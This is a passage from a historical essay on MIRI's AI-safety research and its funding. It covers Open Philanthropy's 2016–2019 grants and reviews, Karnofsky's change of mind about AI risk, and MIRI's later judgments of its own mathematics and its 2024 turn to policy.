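Soares had expected most outside reviewers of each of the three papers to be neither impressed nor hostile. Before the reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the ideas that would one day make AI safe to have very simple cores, and that he took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around". Reviewers who marked a paper down because its proof was easy were therefore using a standard he rejected.

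MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If so, the lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the institute. But outsiders still had no obvious way to recognise progress, a problem Karnofsky had complained about in 2012. A specialist could be impressed by a paper that solved a problem recognised in their own field, as the reviewer who praised the HOL paper was.

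### Half a million dollars

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the danger compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. There was a strong consensus among the advisers that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced world-transforming AI within 20 years. They thought the reviewed output was about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

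Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of its yearly budget. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for the smaller sum:

- It might be wrong about the research, since few people were clearly qualified to judge it.
- MIRI had written about how to give AI the right values as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did.
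- MIRI had helped to bring other people into the field, and might do so again.
- The staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

The grant, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest so far, therefore partly rewarded the institute for spreading a concern, and it is poor evidence that the funder valued the theorems.

The reviewers read nothing from 2011–2013, so their reviews are also indirect evidence about those years. They did not check the tiling paper, the results on truth and probability, or the proof that FairBots cooperate, and they did not consider whether the 2012 survey had made the institute's case clearer. Their doubts about relevance apply best to those years, because the HOL paper continued the earlier work on successors and the advisers discussed that problem directly. Open Philanthropy had steered the selection away from older work, so their estimate of progress applies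 poorly.

The reviews are more useful for judging the people the institute found. Fallenstein and Soares both attended workshops in 2013. Fallenstein's paper with Kumar impressed an independent specialist, but the probability papers Soares co-wrote did not.

### One enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but in 2017, before that reassessment was due, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) lists the reasons. One was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and was generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong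 endorsement, because it had since funded other groups.

The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum that Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. Most of its advisers' opinions had not changed, and on balance they still left it sceptical. But it now saw a stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable, which can be enough for a funder willing to back long shots. However, the decision's value as evidence about the mathematics depends heavily on one reader, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not usually make such a grant for that reason alone.

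This review is still the strongest endorsement of the institute's mathematics by an outside machine learning researcher, and it came more than three years after the turn. Logical induction addressed a question from the 2013 workshops, so the programme deserves some credit for it.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). This time a committee for supporting effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible, investigated the grant, so it is weaker evidence about the theorems than the decisions of 2016 and 2017.

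### Karnofsky's change of mind

On 6 September 2016, the day MIRI announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) how he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He had come across the idea of AI risk in 2007 and wondered why hardly any experts seemed worried. He guessed that they had good reasons and didn't bother to argue, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might well be one of them.

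He then got to know AI researchers better, saw how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He decided that no field had the relevant expertise. The problem mixed technical and social questions and had no direct bearing on anything researchers were then trying to solve.

So he withdrew the argument from silence he had relied on in February 2011. He also stopped believing that tool AI explained their silence, though he did not say tools were a bad idea. He kept his reservations about the institute's research. The 2016 grant decision mainly reflected his opinions and those of Dewey and another programme officer, Nick Beckstead. The three also believed MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject, and they worried about its limited contact with universities.

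Karnofsky's list of causes included no paper, workshop or theorem from the institute. But its staff did influence him through years of informal conversations, which Open Philanthropy said had contributed to its decision to look into AI risk. Bostrom's book may have done what MIRI hoped when it cited the book in 2013 as a reason to write less exposition itself.

He had also been pessimistic about any project without feedback loops, meaning one that couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust. By 2016 he saw reasonable hope for projects that relied mainly on reasoning, partly because many people in the history of philanthropy had shown remarkable foresight that way. He took into account that histories tend to remember the successes. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and desirable, and he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

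This counts against part of his earlier test. A donor who strictly followed his 2012 view of feedback loops would have ignored a danger that he later considered one of the most important causes to fund. The demand for contact with evidence therefore works better as a reason for caution than as a requirement for every project. But his change of mind does not make the institute's research any better, because a worthy cause can attract unpromising work.

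If no field had the expertise to dismiss AI risk in 2011, then the seven computer science professors in the 2016 review were not fully qualified to judge whether MIRI's mathematics would reduce that risk, though they could judge whether its proofs were correct, new or difficult.

### The institute on its own research

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that the purpose of the mathematics was "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident, and had never been to supply designs for a safe AI. He gave the example of infinity, which had confused him at ten and the best mathematicians of 1700. Later mathematicians made the idea precise, and others could then learn it from them. He counted the statement of the Löbian obstacle, the results on cooperation, and logical induction among MIRI's successes of this kind.

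Anna Salamon, by then on MIRI's board, wrote in the same update that without this idea the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". Her comment shows how much of the case depends on accepting deconfusion as a goal. It fits what Yudkowsky had said in 2013, that the obstacle might well be irrelevant but he hoped to learn from it. But confusion is hard to measure. Soares admitted that progress would show up mostly in abstract arguments, with few demonstrations, and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in the work.

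The institute's work also became harder for outsiders to check. In 2017 the institute began a second programme, which used software to test its ideas and looked for a replacement for the method that trains neural networks. Soares later announced that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. He also said that he had come across a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Logicians had been able to check the tiling paper, but they could not check this solution until it was published.

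In December 2020 Soares wrote that the second programme, of 2017, had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was judging that programme, not the mathematics that came out of the 2013 workshops. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it.

By January 2024 the institute had reversed its 2013 pivot and decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. They had two main reasons for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of them more than they expected, which made them think there was less time. Policymakers and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than the leaders expected.

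Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed. She thought that research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run and that its experience with Agent Foundations could help produce theory for regulators. Yudkowsky and Soares were more pessimistic, and believed that people should stop trying to solve the technical problem at their present level of ability and first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

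When its newsletter returned in April 2024, after a gap of nearly two years, MIRI named public communication and policy as its new top priority. By December it was blunter about research, and MIRI (2024) said that technical work, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgment covers the mathematical research. In 2012 Muehlhauser had blamed the lack of a research team on a shortage of money and suitable people. Money was a much weaker explanation by 2024, since the institute had spent at least $5.4 million in each of the previous five years, more than ten times its 2011 budget.

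Amodei and Steinhardt had doubted that the theorems were about the right thing. The institute complained instead that the work had been too slow, and that it and everyone else had run out of time. It did not say that the Löbian obstacle was the wrong problem, and it went on supporting some technical research. But it had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly because outsiders could make progress on it quickly, and by its own account they had not made enough.

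The institute then returned to writing for general readers, which had taken up much of Yudkowsky's time in 2011. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.
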